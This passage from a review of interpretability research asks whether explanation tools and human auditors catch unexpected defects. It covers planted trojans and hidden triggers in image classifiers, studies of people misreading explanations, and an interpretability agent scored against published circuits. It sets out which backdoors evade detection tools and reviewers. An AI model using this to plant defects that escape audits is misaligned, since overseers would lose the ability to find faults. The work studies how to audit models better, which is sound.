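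|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise in the training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Training on images with altered textures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training on images altered to fool the network | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Hidden trigger that causes a wrong answer | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number printed on some training images | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faces blurred in the training images | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
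| One class missing from the training images | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five methods detected the most severe anomalies, but those anomalies also made the models much less accurate. The models trained with heavy noise, for example, got at most 40% of test images right, so an ordinary accuracy test would have caught them without an explanation method. The hidden triggers reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point, so an auditor would depend much more on the tool to find them.

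Methods that did well on one kind of defect did not reliably do well on another. Caricatures detected all six hidden triggers but only one of the four models trained with printed class numbers. Integrated Gradients detected only one of the triggers but all four of the printed-number models.

With two other distance measures, a few methods did detect a missing class or blurred faces. These detections could easily be luck. If a defective model's explanations were no different from a normal model's, it would still have the highest of the 13 scores about one time in 13, and the researchers ran many such tests.

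The test was deliberately easy, so the failures are more informative than the successes. Real models differ in much more than their random seeds, which would make an odd one harder to pick out, and half of the hidden triggers each appeared in 30–50% of the training images.

A second experiment showed that the tools could reveal some defects to someone who already knew which photographs to use. For defects that affected particular images, the researchers took 40 ordinary images and 40 on which the defective model should behave differently. They then calculated how often a random affected image had a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one. Integrated Gradients, which had detected only one trigger on ordinary photographs, ranked the pair correctly 94–99% of the time for all six triggers. The four attribution methods also did fairly well on the model trained with blurred faces, at 76–87%,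 when the affected images were harmonica photographs that contained faces.

### Why an absence is hard to see

A missing class is hard to detect partly because a random sample of photographs rarely includes it. If 50 photographs are drawn at random from 1,000 equally common classes, there is a 95% chance that none shows the missing one.

But the right photographs didn't help much either. Across the three missing classes and all methods and layers, only two of 33 results passed 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that leaving out one class hardly changes what a network learns, because classes share most of their features. A network trained without backpacks can still learn about straps and fabric from other objects. A map might then highlight the straps as usual, and only the predicted class would be wrong.

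A related problem is that a model can use the absence of something as evidence. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) shows that networks commonly do this, especially to separate similar classes. For example, a network may become more confident that a dog is an Irish setter if the photograph contains no snout typical of other breeds.

Suppose a classifier's score for "Irish setter" is s − p, where s is the strength of the setter's features and p is the strength of other breeds' snouts. In a typical setter photograph, s = 1 and p = 0. An attribution map highlights the setter's features and shows nothing for p, because the photograph contains no other breed's snout. The map would look the same if the classifier ignored other breeds. In a spaniel photograph with s = 0.6 and p = 1, a map for the answer "Irish setter" can give the snout a score of −1, which shows that other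 breeds' snouts count against the answer.

As a simple change to standard practice, Hesse and colleagues propose making maps for an answer on images from *other* classes and looking for negative scores. They also propose generating images that minimise a unit's activity, in addition to those that maximise it. Neither step requires the user to name the missing concept, but the images must include it somewhere. Noise can also produce negative scores, so the user still has to check them.

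The engineer could face this problem too if her classifier treated a missing tag as a sign of a healthy knee. An untagged X-ray has no tag for an ordinary map to mark.

### A classifier in place of the human observer

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They argue that explanations often contain plenty of information about an unknown signal, but people can't see it. To test this, they replaced the human observer with a second classifier that had to decide whether a given explanation came from a defective model.

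The researchers used computer-generated images of simple shapes from dSprites and 3dshapes, and planted one of three signals in them: a small square, a stripe, or random noise over the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 defective and 100 normal models. They then trained a second classifier to tell the two kinds apart, using labelled explanations from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. Its test accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would score 50%.

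| Images | Planted signal | Attribution maps | Training-point ranking | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites | Stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites | Noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes | Square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

Some 3dshapes images had no planted signal and belonged to classes unrelated to it. The researchers saw nothing in the maps for these images that would help a person, but the classifier was right at least 98% of the time. On similar dSprites images, it was right only 59–69% of the time.

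These findings seem to contradict those of Adebayo and colleagues. The discrepancy could come from differences in the tool, the metric or the observer, but the choice of tool explains little of it, because both teams tested Integrated Gradients. The simpler images may also have made the task easier.

The metric probably explains part of the difference. Suppose a defect makes one corner of every map slightly brighter, while the rest of the map varies from model to model. SSIM averages over the whole map and would hardly change, but a classifier could learn to check that corner. Cardozo and colleagues also found that SSIM failed to expose a fake tool that produced pure noise, which scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, compared with 1.0 for a perfect map. This criticism may not apply to the original experiments, because Adebayo and colleagues measured a similarity below 0.00023 between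 two images of random noise. The two teams probably scaled their maps differently.

The biggest difference is the information the observer had. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each signal, using labelled examples of models with exactly that defect. The stripe classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models that relied on the stripe, without any explicit instruction to look for one. The engineer has seen no such examples. Denain and Steinhardt's anomaly score falls between the two, because it uses 12 normal models but no examples of the defect.

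The two results are therefore compatible, because explanations can contain evidence of a defect that people overlook. A developer who suspects a certain shortcut could train models that use it and build a detector. To show that this works for unsuspected defects, researchers would have to train the second classifier on some signals, such as squares and stripes, and test it on others, such as noise.

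### Trojans and an edge detector

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 defects in a ResNet-50. Each was a trojan, a trigger that makes a network give an unexpected output. Four triggers were small pictures pasted onto a photograph, such as a smiley face that made the network label the image "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were ordinary objects in the photograph, such as a fork, which made the network label the image "cicada".

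The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a pasted trigger. They measured how well each method's map correlated with the trigger's true position, and compared the result with that of an edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though five other methods did modestly better than the detector on average.

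The edge detector was a fairly strong baseline, because a pasted picture has plenty of edges. Denain and Steinhardt point out that most of the methods located the trigger approximately. But a user learns little about the network from a map that is no better than edge detection. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and measures how the network's output changes, which is much like the engineer covering the tag.

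All of this requires the user to have an image with the trigger. Feature synthesis tools don't need one, because they generate an image or patch that pushes the network towards a chosen answer. For example, a user could generate patches for "cicada" and notice that they look like forks. Casper and colleagues showed the output of nine such tools to 1,000 people, who had to choose the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best tools did much better than guessing, but none helped people find the triggers more than half the time on average.

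Even these results may be optimistic. The correct trigger was always among the options, so participants only had to recognise it, whereas an auditor would have to think of it. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, which may make them easier to find than real faults.

None of the tools helped people identify the style triggers, although these caused the planted answer in 82–100% of test images, compared with 31–43% for the ordinary objects. A strong defect can therefore be harder to find than a weak one. Similarly, the attribution maps of Adebayo and colleagues missed the blurred background, and those in the dSprites experiment were least informative about noise. These signals cover much or all of the image, so a tool that highlights locations has no obvious region to highlight.

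One of the nine tools also found faults that nobody had planted. It searched a large set of natural images for ones that would mislead the network when pasted into another photograph. For instance, adding a cat could make the network mistake an envelope for a carton. The researchers checked such findings by pasting the images into photographs and counting the wrong answers.

### Later tools that search for themselves

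Later work on classifiers has tested more methods and reduced the need for a user to pick the right image. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) note that accuracy tests often miss a shortcut if the test images come from the same source as the training images. They found that two methods, SHAP and Attri-Net, could reliably identify faulty behaviour. SHAP estimates each part's contribution by including and leaving out different combinations of parts, while Attri-Net is a classifier designed to be interpretable from the start. Adebayo and colleagues tested neither, so their negative results don't apply to every kind of explanation.

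Another approach, SpRAy, makes attribution maps for many images and groups similar maps. If the maps in a group all highlight a corner, they might reveal a tag there without anyone having to suspect it first. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the link between the shortcut and the answer. Such images matter because they show what the model does when the shortcut and the real evidence disagree. Delzer and Bender know of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling the images by hand, which is often impractical.

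The most direct successor to the planted-signal experiments is *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model agent audits a classifier using tools to generate images, edit them and query the classifier. The agent proposes something the classifier might rely on, changes it in test images and observes the classifier's scores. It then predicts which new images will score high or low. If its predictions are poor, it revises its hypothesis and tries again, usually for two to four rounds.

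Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with planted preferences, such as a bird detector that responds more strongly to birds on a beach. The agent's explanations predicted the models' behaviour better than those of earlier agents that didn't check their conclusions. When a model required two attributes together, the agent found both in 80% of cases, while an earlier agent never did. When either attribute was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding one explanation that worked.

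It also reported previously undocumented behaviour in two widely used models. CLIP, which matches images with text, relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and a version of YOLOv8 trained for driving relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Tests on new images supported both findings. Most people would readily believe either one, so they are closer to findings that nobody had listed than to improbable ones.

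The benchmark also included unexpected defects. Some models had a preference that matches common associations, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a woman wears the apron, while others had the opposite preference and responded more strongly to men. The agent explained the unexpected defects less accurately, even though they were otherwise of the same kind, but its explanations improved with further rounds of checking.

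Li and colleagues think confirmation bias is the likely reason, because the language model's own expectations influence the investigation. Another possible reason is that image generators are less reliable for unusual combinations, which would make the agent's experiments worse even without bias. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the agent real photographs of men and women in aprons.

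## Studies of people using explanations

An oversight tool can report a surprising finding correctly and still change nothing, because a person usually has to read the report and act on it. An audit can lose the finding in three ways: the tool never shows it, the person doesn't notice it, or the person notices it and dismisses it. The chance that it gets through is

P(reported) = P(shown) × P(noticed, if shown) × P(accepted, if noticed).

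Suppose a tool shows auditors 80% of surprising findings, and they notice half of what it shows and accept half of what they notice. Then 20% of the findings reach the audit report. A tool that showed every surprising finding would raise this only to 25%, while auditors who accepted every true surprising finding they noticed would raise it to 40%.

Many studies record only a person's final judgement, so readers can't tell at what stage a finding was lost. In the blinded study of spurious signals, for example, a middling rating for a defective model could mean that people hadn't seen the signal or that they had seen it and thought it harmless. Researchers could separate these cases by asking people to list everything that looks odd before asking for a verdict. Few researchers do this, but it is sometimes possible to tell from participants' comments which case applies.

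### Belief in explained predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each. In their agreement task, people saw one prediction by an image classifier with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the names of the classes so that people would have to use the explanation instead of their own knowledge.

| Explanation | Images | Believed when the model was right | Believed when it was wrong | Ratio |
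|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.31 |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 1.37 |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 1.05 |
| GradCAM | Everyday photographs | 70.8% | 55.2% | 1.28 |
| BagNet | Everyday photographs | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.02 |

BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image. ProtoPNet compares regions with patches of training images, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree. With all four methods, people believed most of the wrong predictions. The last column gives the likelihood ratio from earlier sections. Even at a ratio of 1.37, if half of a model's predictions were right, then when people believed a prediction, it would be right only 58% of the time.

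The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias. However, they had no group that judged predictions without explanations, because the class names were hidden and those people would have had no basis for judging. This means the task can't show how much of the belief the explanations caused. Some participants may say yes to most predictions regardless of the explanation.

The distinction task reduces this problem. People saw explanations for four possible answers side by side and had to pick the correct answer, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With GradCAM on birds, they succeeded 71% of the time when the model was right, which shows that the maps contained information people could use when they had something to compare. When the model was wrong, which is when an auditor most needs help, they succeeded only 26% of the time.

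People also missed information that was on the screen. BagNet always chooses the answer whose heatmap shows the most evidence, so participants could identify its choice by finding the reddest of four maps. On bird images, they identified it 50% of the time when BagNet was right and 30% when it was wrong. Kim, Meister and colleagues suspect that the four maps look alike to people.

They also compared people's confidence with three automatic scores for how well a GradCAM map covers the object in the picture. The correlation was close to zero, so the scores didn't predict which maps people would find convincing.

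*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) reports a more encouraging result, with 1,150 participants. One of the classifiers in the study separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Participants studied 15 images over three rounds, with the classifier's answers and usually an explanation. After each round, they predicted its answers to new images without explanations. In the last round, people who had studied GradCAM maps were right 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those who had seen no maps. A third group, whose maps highlighted visually striking regions but contained no information about the classifier, was right 61% of the time.

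People can learn from a faithful map that a classifier uses something other than the animal. The conditions were favourable, because the classifier had only two possible answers and one simple rule explained most of the answers it gave. When the same researchers chose a set of photographs, half of which an ordinary classifier had got wrong, none of the six attribution methods improved people's predictions overall. The engineer's case is closer to the snow example than to these varied errors, as long as her X-rays include the tag.

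### Prior beliefs and the ranking of methods

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. People are more likely to reject a valid argument that no birds can fly than one of the same form that no cats can fly. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, point out that this can distort tests in which people use an explanation to predict a model's answer. If the model usually answers as a person would, people can do well by answering the question themselves.

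They therefore compared two language models that answer questions about a passage. One was fairly accurate. They had trained the other to take the question's last word and reply with its first occurrence in the passage, a planted behaviour that nobody would expect. The 123 crowd workers predicted the models' answers, either unaided or with the ten most important words highlighted by one of two attribution methods. After each prediction, they saw the model's actual answer. Some passages contained an extra sentence designed to mislead a model but not a person.

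| Model and passages | No explanation | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, ordinary passages | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Accurate model, misleading sentence added | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| Last-word model, ordinary passages | 16% | 69% | 58% |
| Last-word model, misleading sentence added | 12% | 72% | 63% |

Integrated Gradients did better for the accurate model, which behaved as people expected, while the plain gradient did better for the model that behaved unexpectedly. A developer who tested only on the accurate model would have picked Integrated Gradients, which was less helpful for the other model.

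Without highlights, people never learned the last-word rule, even though they saw the model's real answer every time. On ordinary passages, they gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time and the model's answer only 16% of the time. The highlights helped a great deal, but people may not have understood the rule even then, because the highlighted words could include the answer itself and they may just have copied it. Each combination of model, passages and explanation also had only about ten people.

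In a second experiment, 48 people saw highlights from two models and chose the one likely to perform better. When choosing between the accurate model and the last-word model, they were right 89% of the time with the gradient and 95% with Integrated Gradients. When the alternative was a weaker but sensible model, they were right 85% of the time with the gradient but 52% with Integrated Gradients. In this harder comparison, people complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant in half of their comments on Integrated Gradients, compared with about 15% for the gradient.

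González and colleagues leave open whether Integrated Gradients was the more faithful of the two methods. If it was, people were dismissing accurate output because it looked wrong to them; otherwise, their complaints were justified. The experiment can't show which is true because nobody knew which words the two sensible models had actually used.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, found a similar gap between how people rated explanations and how well they performed with them. The 136 participants worked with an AI's answers to questions about a text, and half of the answers were wrong. The explanations included highlights from attribution methods, highlights chosen by people, and text written by ChatGPT. Integrated Gradients, an attribution method, received the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet the people who used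 it performed best. Two groups without explanations did better than those who saw ChatGPT's text or the human-chosen highlights.

The differences in performance between groups weren't statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that Integrated Gradients helped. More clearly, participants who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with its explanations generally did better. Pafla and colleagues note that this may be a result of the test itself, since distrust is useful when half of the answers are wrong. Their results extend to text the concern about persuasive explanations that HIVE raised for images. They also suggest that developers shouldn't choose tools by user satisfaction, although a more accurate AI might reverse the relationship between trust and performance.

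### Biases in invented animals

Researchers can keep people's prior beliefs from influencing a study by inventing the subject matter. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, generated pictures of two block-like animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, colour and block shape also correlated with the type of animal. The researchers then changed one attribute at a time and measured the effect on the trained classifier. Changing the legs flipped its prediction for 42% of images, and changing the colour flipped it for 7%. Changing the background flipped it for 3%, but in no consistent direction, so they counted the background as irrelevant.

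They wanted to know whether explanations would help people find these biases better than the classifier's plain output, shown as a grid of 50 images in five columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. In a first study of 43 people (50 before exclusions), only 49% recognised from the grid that colour mattered, which left plenty of room for improvement.

The main study had 240 participants, of whom 192 remained after exclusions. Each saw the grid, counterfactuals or concept explanations. Counterfactuals were rows of generated images that changed step by step until the classifier's answer changed. Concept explanations highlighted image regions that matched patterns in the network's activity. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The table gives the share who judged correctly.

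| Attribute | Relevant to the classifier? | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Yes | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour | Yes | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background | No | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture | No | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| All five | | 81% | 85% | 32% |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid, and people did worse with the concept explanations than if they had guessed. The concept explanations failed mainly because they could not show which property of a highlighted object mattered. An animal may be important for its colour, its shape or its posture, but the highlight looks the same in each case, so people had no chance to notice which it was.

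Participants missed the colour bias for a different reason. Some saw that both kinds of animal could be blue and concluded that colour couldn't matter, because they expected a relevant attribute to fit every image. Most people who reasoned this way missed the bias. Others correctly wrote that Peeky was *more likely* to be blue. So even without any beliefs about the subject, people had expectations about what evidence should look like, and these led some of them to dismiss a real effect.

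Participants were sometimes right to dismiss a change they noticed. The counterfactuals changed the background about a tenth as much as they changed the animals' colour. Of the participants who commented on the background, 29 saw no change, 12 saw one and wrongly called the background relevant, and 9 saw one but correctly decided it was too small to matter. A tool that encouraged people to accept everything they noticed would have produced more false alarms here.

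During pilot tests, Sixt and colleagues found that people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Studies that measure only willingness to deploy a model may therefore miss cases where a participant found the defect but did not mind it.

### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

Most participants in the studies described so far were laypeople. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of two popular tools on a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, as someone might do to fill in missing values. This caused a sharp spike at 38 in the tool's chart of age against income.

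Four of the 11 participants showed some suspicion of the spike, where any mention of confusion or a need for more testing counted as suspicion. Only one noticed that three categories of government worker were the same category under different names. Ten recognised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, but the researchers had asked them directly whether it would. For the spike, the researchers had asked only about the relationship between age and income. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

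One participant described the spike and then accepted it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This participant took the chart as a reason to believe the anomaly instead of a reason to investigate it. Another ran a statistical test on age, found that the result agreed with the tool, and concluded that nothing was wrong. The test could confirm only that the pattern was in the data. Asking how the pattern got there would have exposed the fault.

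Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw explanations with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely than the others to voice suspicions, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. About two-thirds of all participants gave it a favourable rating. One person who saw a rearranged explanation worked its details into a story about a well-paid, college-educated married person and found that it made "actual sense".

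The rearranged explanations were false, so accepting them is a different error from dismissing a true surprise. But it weakens the common argument that people will at least filter out nonsense. The same kind of reader explained away a real anomaly and accepted an invented ranking. Experience helped somewhat, as people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

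### Experts who miss what is in front of them

Radiologists are far more practised at reading images than most users of oversight tools. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 of them to look for small nodules in lung scans. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, many times larger than a typical nodule. Twenty of the 24 didn't report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that most of them had looked directly at it.

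Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. It is a clear case of the second loss, since the gorilla was on the screen and the radiologists couldn't dismiss something they hadn't noticed. Missing the gorilla didn't harm their task, because it has no medical meaning. But the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* covers other radiology studies in which the unexpected object did matter, such as a large breast mass. It also describes a related problem, in which noticing one abnormality makes a radiologist less likely to notice others in the same image.

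People also miss things they *are* looking for if those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner first measured this in 2005. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, their participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The participants were untrained, as *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes, so the result did not show whether experts would do better.

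Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a hospital. Over nine months they inserted 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. About 1% of the images the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 images in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the hospital.

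The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too, including that the radiologists there knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues consider motivation an unlikely explanation, because people should try at least as hard when they believe the patients are real. The frequency of each target also seems to matter. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

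Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, explains that when targets are rare, people find fewer of them and raise fewer false alarms. This suggests that people stop searching sooner, so they notice less, and that they demand stronger evidence, so they dismiss more of what they notice. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 members of the public and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses in concentration.

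### Tests in which every model has a defect

Researchers often test oversight tools on models that all contain a planted defect. The search experiments suggest that people will do better in such tests than in real audits, where serious defects may be rare. Auditors who know a defect is present have reason to keep looking and to take small oddities seriously.

Suppose auditors examine 1,000 models, ten of which are defective, and perform as the radiologists who read mammograms did. At the radiologists' laboratory detection rate of 88%, the auditors would find about nine of the ten, but at the clinical rate they would find about seven. The radiologists in the clinic also flagged 20% of the healthy cases. At that rate the auditors would raise 198 false alarms among the 990 sound models, and only 3% of the models they flagged would be defective. A test without any sound models would reveal none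 of these false alarms, and an auditor who called every model defective would get a perfect score for detection.

Auditing a model is different from reading a mammogram, and may take days rather than minutes. The figures are also weak evidence about automated auditors, which make errors of their own. But adding sound models to a test is an easy precaution, and it matters most if the auditors don't know how many of the models are sound.

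Auditors who are told which kind of defect to expect are like the radiologists searching for nodules in the gorilla study. Finding that defect doesn't show that they would notice anything else. If they know that each model has exactly one planted behaviour, they also have a reason to stop once they have found it. Researchers could add a second, unrelated defect without mentioning it. This would probably work only once per auditor, because auditors who have learned about one hidden defect will look for another.

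Practice on planted defects might make auditors more alert, but the benefit may be narrow. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* tested seven ways to reduce misses in visual search. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. A later study, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread such practice targets through the task and reduced misses. But when people had to look for two rare letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared as a practice target. If audits work the same way, auditors who practise on hospital tags will get better at finding them, but may be no better at finding a defect that nobody has thought to plant.

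## Benchmarks built on known concepts and published expert findings

Benchmarks can make automated tools better at finding only what researchers already know, much as people who practise on known defects may get better at finding only those. Many benchmarks test whether a tool can detect a concept that researchers have chosen or reproduce an explanation that experts have published. Both kinds are convenient to run because they come with an answer key. But a tool gets no credit for reporting something the key leaves out, and it loses points for contradicting a mistake in the key.

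### Scoring an agent against published circuits

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested an agent that analyses circuits, which are sets of model components, mostly attention heads, that together perform a task. GPT-2 Small uses the best-known circuit to complete the sentence about Mary, John and the bottle of milk. Its 18 heads include name movers, which copy the recipient's name to the end of the sentence.

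The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, receives 20 prompts and a list of the components in a circuit. For each component, it studies some initial results, proposes several hypotheses, and designs experiments to test them. It can check which words a head attends to, translate the head's output into likely next words, or patch in activity from another prompt. It then writes a short description of what the component does, and Claude groups components that seem to have the same function.

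Haklay and colleagues compared the results with six published analyses. Each had sorted between 8 and 64 components into groups and described what each group does. They used three scores, two of which rely on GPT-5 as a judge:

- Component descriptions: GPT-5 reads the agent's description of a component and picks the published description that matches it. The score is the share of components for which it picks the right one.
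- Group descriptions: GPT-5 does the same for each of the agent's groups. The score is the share of a group's components that belong to the published group GPT-5 picked, averaged over the groups.
- Grouping: the share of components that end up in corresponding groups when the agent's groups are paired with the published ones in the best possible way. This score ignores the descriptions.

The agent scored fairly well but usually didn't match the experts perfectly. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and wrote its descriptions in one pass, did about as well.

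Some agreement with published findings is easy to achieve. In one task, GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The published grouping puts the circuit's four MLPs in one group and its eight attention heads in the other, so anyone could reproduce it by sorting the components by type, without running an experiment.

The scores also don't reflect anything the agent finds beyond the published account. In one run, the agent tested a name mover head on sentences about companies and reported that the head works only for human names. The published description doesn't include this restriction. If the agent was right, it had discovered something new about the head, but its score would probably have been the same without the extra experiment.

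### When the published account is doubtful

An earlier analysis of a small Pythia model labelled one attention head a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

This head is the only one in its published group, and the circuit has 14 components. An agent would lose 1/14 of the component score, or about seven percentage points, for correctly describing the head as doing something else instead of repeating the label.

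The 42% figure doesn't prove that the label is wrong, because the head may follow the pattern more reliably in sentences about people giving things to each other, which the original analysis studied. A good description might be that the head attends to the previous token in some contexts, but the answer key has no such option.

Another disagreement concerns how a Llama model tracks which object is in which box. The published analysis labels 40 of its attention heads "value fetchers", meaning that they attend to the object in the correct box and copy it into the answer. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 prompts. Twenty-eight attended most strongly to the correct object less than half the time, and one did so only 2% of the time. For five heads, the output pointed to a wrong object more than half the time.

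The label may still fit the group better than the individual heads. When the researchers replaced a head's activity with activity from another prompt, the probability of the correct object rose noticeably in at most 18% of cases, so individual heads don't usually make the correct object less likely. An expert account like this is a reasonable hypothesis about the model, but the benchmark treats it as ground truth.

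### Memory and guesswork

Language models learn from published papers, so they may already know the findings that a benchmark uses as correct answers. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about GPT-2's name circuit without letting it run any experiments. It correctly gave the layer and number of all three name movers and described what they do. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude's prior knowledge would have been easy to miss, because Claude never said during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms.

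Claude could also guess published findings. It said it didn't know the box-tracking circuit, but it suggested that the model links each object to its box, finds the box named in the question and retrieves the object, which broadly matches the published analysis. Researchers have analysed only a few circuits in detail, mostly for simple tasks with few sensible explanations. A tool can therefore score well on these circuits by giving the kind of explanation experts tend to reach.

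To find out whether the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed noise into the results for the name circuit:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

The agent sees the real result at α = 0 and only noise at α = 1. Its scores changed little up to α = 0.7 and then fell substantially. Memory alone can't explain Claude's performance, because noise wouldn't have affected its scores if it had been reciting the circuit.

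The lack of a decline at lower noise levels could be a sign of memorisation, but an agent could also see the pattern by comparing several prompts, without having memorised anything. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the right name and 5% to each of four other words, and that each prompt is shuffled differently. At α = 0.6, the right name would still get 44% on average and each of the other words 14%. At α = 0.9, the averages would be 26% and 18.5%, which are hard to tell apart over 10 or 20 prompts.

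Claude may still have drawn on memory for hypotheses that the experiments then confirmed. Researchers could test this by renumbering the heads within each layer. The network would compute the same thing, but any head numbers Claude had memorised would be wrong.

### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that doesn't need a published account. If two heads do the same job, exchanging them should hardly affect the model. Each head has KQ weights, which determine where it attends, and OV weights, which determine what information it passes on. The researchers swap one set of weights at a time between two heads and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change:

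distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. The researchers measured the distance between every pair of heads on 40 prompts.

In a good grouping, heads are closer to members of their own group than to other heads. Let a be a head's average distance to the rest of its group, and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

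s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

which lies between −1 and 1. A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 scores 0.33. The average over all heads gives the score for the grouping:

| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, mean | Agent, best run | Correlation with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Names, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
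| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The last column is a rank correlation between the swap score and the grouping score, which measures agreement with the experts. The table omits the task about years because all of its heads belong to one published group, so there is no second group to compare them with.

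The experts' groups beat random ones on every task. On four of the five tasks, groupings that agreed more with the experts also tended to score higher on the swap test. This is some evidence for both the experts and the metric, since they rely on different kinds of experiment and would be unlikely to agree so often if either were worthless. But the correlation can't show which to believe when they disagree, because a metric that shared the experts' mistakes would correlate with their groupings better than a perfect metric would.

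The doubtful previous-token head is in the Pythia task, where the correlation is close to zero, but one head out of 14 probably can't explain the whole result. On acronyms, the agent's best run scored almost twice as high as the experts. The agent may have found a better grouping, or it may have been lucky, because there were only eight heads to sort and this was the best of 15 groupings.

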